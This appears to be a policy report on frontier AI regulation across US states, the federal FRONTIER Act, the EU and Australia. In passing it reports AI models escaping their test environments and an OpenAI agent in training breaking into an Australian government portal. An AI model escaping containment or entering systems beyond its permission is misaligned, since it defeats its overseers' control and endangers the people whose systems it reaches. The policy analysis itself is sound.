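When governments' duties differ only in strictness, a company can obey them all by obeying the strictest. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital, and patients are hurt. The developer must report this to New York within 72 hours, to the EU's AI Office within five days if it follows the code, and to California within 15 days. This is tedious, but the developer can write one account within 72 hours, send it to all three, and later add the root-cause analysis that the EU expects.

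A developer regulated by several governments may be unable to obey one without disobeying another. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. If the EU's AI Office demanded to evaluate a model while such an order covered it, the developer might have to disobey either the US or the EU.

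*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports another example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. These requirements could conflict, but they don't come from the frontier AI laws, which mostly duplicate one another.

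Governments can reduce duplication by sharing reports, but when their rules conflict, one of them has to yield. Within the United States, courts set aside a state law that conflicts with a valid federal one. No court can do that between the United States and the EU, so the two would have to negotiate a solution, such as an exemption for foreign officials who evaluate models under agreed security rules.

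### Fighting state laws without a statute

Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried other means, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force that works only on challenges to the states' AI laws. Under the same order, a state whose AI rules officials consider "onerous" cannot receive some of the money from a federal broadband programme. A president can direct federal lawyers and attach some conditions to grants, but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has repeatedly made that objection, according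 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The best-known lawsuits, brought by xAI and the Justice Department, concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which is not one of the frontier AI laws. Colorado replaced the Act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly displace laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. By late November, no court appeared to have ruled in a case brought by the task force or on the Commission's theory.

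Political pressure may have had more effect in Utah. A bill there, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed, but its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting state senator in June and plans to reintroduce it. Illinois passed its own law despite the executive order.

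### What the federal bills would require

Three of the federal proposals under consideration in late 2026 are versions of one plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 4 June they released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections in the draft, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes audits of large developers twice a year. In July the two representatives turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

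| Proposal | Main duties | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Minimum standards for safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Bars new state duties on developers in three areas, with no end date | In committee |
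| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan would revise it | The same, plus wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps build new AI | Displaces only less protective laws | Outline released on 19 November; no full text |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
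- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also register, publish a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to check that it followed the framework.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate. That organisation would report to officials and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

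A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the minimum requirements for frameworks that the state laws leave largely to developers. The standard for adequacy is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could disagree widely when applying this standard, because nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

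Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $1 million each, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. In the earlier example of a developer that gains $411 million by rushing a release, a single violation would have to continue for 411 days before the maximum fines matched the gain. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which California's Attorney General cannot do under SB 53's own penalty clause.

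### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as Section 9's targets. But a state might argue that the word "new" exempts duties that predate the federal law.

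States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. California could therefore probably continue its suit against OpenAI, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, because they fall outside the three areas where states would lose authority.

The ban on state duties would be broader than the federal duties that replaced them. Only developers above 10^26 FLOP would have to report incidents to the federal government, but states could no longer pass laws requiring developers to report incidents involving any AI model. If a start-up distilled a capable model using little compute and its agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, a general data-breach law might apply, but no law specific to AI could require a report. The Under Secretary could raise the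 federal thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could close this gap.

A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue for violations of the federal duties. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a binding federal outcome could end it. A lenient administration could therefore accept a small settlement and end a case that a state would have pursued.

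Trahan's revision would make the federal law a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in place. Deciding which laws are more protective would be difficult. The federal bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but California protects whistleblowers and the bill's summary mentions no such protection. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, California could keep its whistleblower rules but lose its longer deadline. If they compared each law as a whole, they would have to weigh California's whistleblower rules against its longer deadline.

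The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. They count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the president could veto a bill that passed both. At the debate that Keith covered, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either.

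### One national rule or several state laws

The first argument for a single rule is cost. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The patchwork of frontier laws is much smaller than CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which covers AI of every kind. Only three states have frontier laws of the kind discussed here, and those laws share most of their definitions. But Massachusetts and Michigan are considering their own bills, and Schruers fears that differing rules could drive smaller services out of some states.

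Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent that patchwork. Expertise is a better argument for one regulator than cost. Suppose a well-staffed federal office has a 50 per cent chance of noticing an important omission in a developer's report, while three small state offices have a 15 per cent chance each. If the states work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

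1 − 0.85^3 ≈ 39 per cent.

The single office does better, but if each state had an office as good as the federal one, the chance would rise to 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5^3), and some duplication would be worth paying for.

States can also act when the federal government does not. California sued OpenAI while Congress was still debating what to require. Legislators can also learn from states that try different rules, as the sponsors of the federal bill appear to have done with Illinois's audits. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze in June, according to Broadband Breakfast. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

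This last position is the most persuasive while no federal regulator exists. If a federal law displaced state duties before the new Under Secretary had staff and rules, there would be little enforcement in the meantime. The law should therefore displace each state duty only once its federal replacement is working.

### Why modest laws passed

CSIS compared nine sets of rules up to June 2026, including six state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. All nine had developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. The state bills that passed stayed close to these shared practices, which large developers already mostly followed.

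Stronger measures mostly disappeared from state bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes this requirement. California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar duty, along with its release limit. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states converging on it.

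The comparison is good evidence of what legislators could pass over the industry's objections at the time, but the sample is small and the sponsors coordinated, so it is weak evidence of a lasting political limit. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and after a summer in which models broke out of their test environments, the shutdown power returned in the FRONTIER Act and in California's November proposals.

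None of this shows that the modest laws make models safe. A law that mostly requires what developers already do is easy to comply with but may change little. CSIS cites a rating by the organisation SaferAI, which judged every company's risk management weak or very weak and gave the best a score of 34 per cent. No state has tried the stronger bills, so their failure does not show that they would have been ineffective. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find security flaws, but CSIS notes that no authority could have forced a less cautious company to do the same.

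### Ways to reduce duplication

Governments can cut paperwork without giving up their own laws. They can accept a report or audit made for another authority, treat compliance with another government's rule as compliance with their own, or agree on definitions so that one document meets each government's requirements.

Sharing reports is the easiest part of dividing enforcement among several governments. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would send each incident report once, to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who had opted in would get copies.

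Audits take more work to share, because each law requires auditors to check different things. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one so far. If four more states followed, five separate audits at $1 million each would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1 per cent of that revenue, and would take up five teams from a small pool of qualified people. One team could instead examine the company once and write a short supplement for each state. Any mistake the team made could then affect every state, so each should keep the right to ask for further checks.

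Under all three state laws, developers can follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's own incident reporting rules, but it doesn't replace frameworks or audits. Congress has not yet passed a law requiring incident reports from frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement would be a strong candidate for designation. It covers any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Medicare incident.

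The federal bill would depart from the definitions that the three states share. Among companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, one with $30 million in annual sales and $2 billion in annual AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. One with $600 million in sales and $200 million in AI spending would be large under the state laws but not under the federal bill. If a federal floor left the state laws in force, each company would have to check both tests.

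### Australia's plan for foreign developers

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require by law that all frontier AI companies operating in the country adopt safety and security protections. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties.

| Proposed duty | Closest existing rule |
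|---|---|
| Keep security controls through development and deployment | The EU code's protections for model weights |
| Identify and manage serious risks | The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | The EU code's outside evaluators |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | The deadlines in the state laws and the EU code |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | The frameworks that the state laws require |
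| Respond to updated standards and rules | The EU code's requirement to keep up with the state of the art |

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The EU had been able to enforce similar duties since August, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover". A developer that follows the EU code already produces much of the evidence Australia is likely to want, so accepting that evidence would save work for both the developer and the regulator.

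The government also released and accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident. Among other things, it agreed to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents, and changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. It also agreed to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Accepting these recommendations does not commit it to adopting any of these measures.

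The government has yet to make most of the important choices. It has not defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident, and has not specified what "rapidly" means. It has set no penalties or starting date, and has not decided whether directors could be personally liable. A parliamentary committee advised in October that Australia should expand its limits on using companies' voluntary disclosures against them, but the announcement did not mention this. The committee's full report was due by 30 November.

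Australia's leverage over a foreign developer comes mainly from its market. A company that earned $1 billion of its $50 billion revenue in Australia would rather spend a few million dollars on evaluations and reports than lose those customers. The government can also refuse to buy from a company that breaks the rules and collect fines from its local assets. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A developer with no Australian assets would be harder to punish, because American courts generally do not enforce another government's fines.

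Market access gives Australia less influence over what a company does elsewhere. If the regulator demanded a 30-day delay for more tests, the company could still release the model on time in every other country. At the 10 per cent loss of monthly revenue used earlier, the delay would cost it about $8 million (2 per cent of $411 million). The people most at risk might not be the company's customers. The OpenAI agent was still in training when it got into the Australian portal, so a ban on selling the finished model in Australia would not have stopped it. OpenAI then sent its warning to a generic inbox that officials checked once a day. A staffed emergency contact and a duty to use it would fix the reporting problem cheaply, but to prevent another intrusion, either the regulator or American officials would have to inspect training outside Australia.
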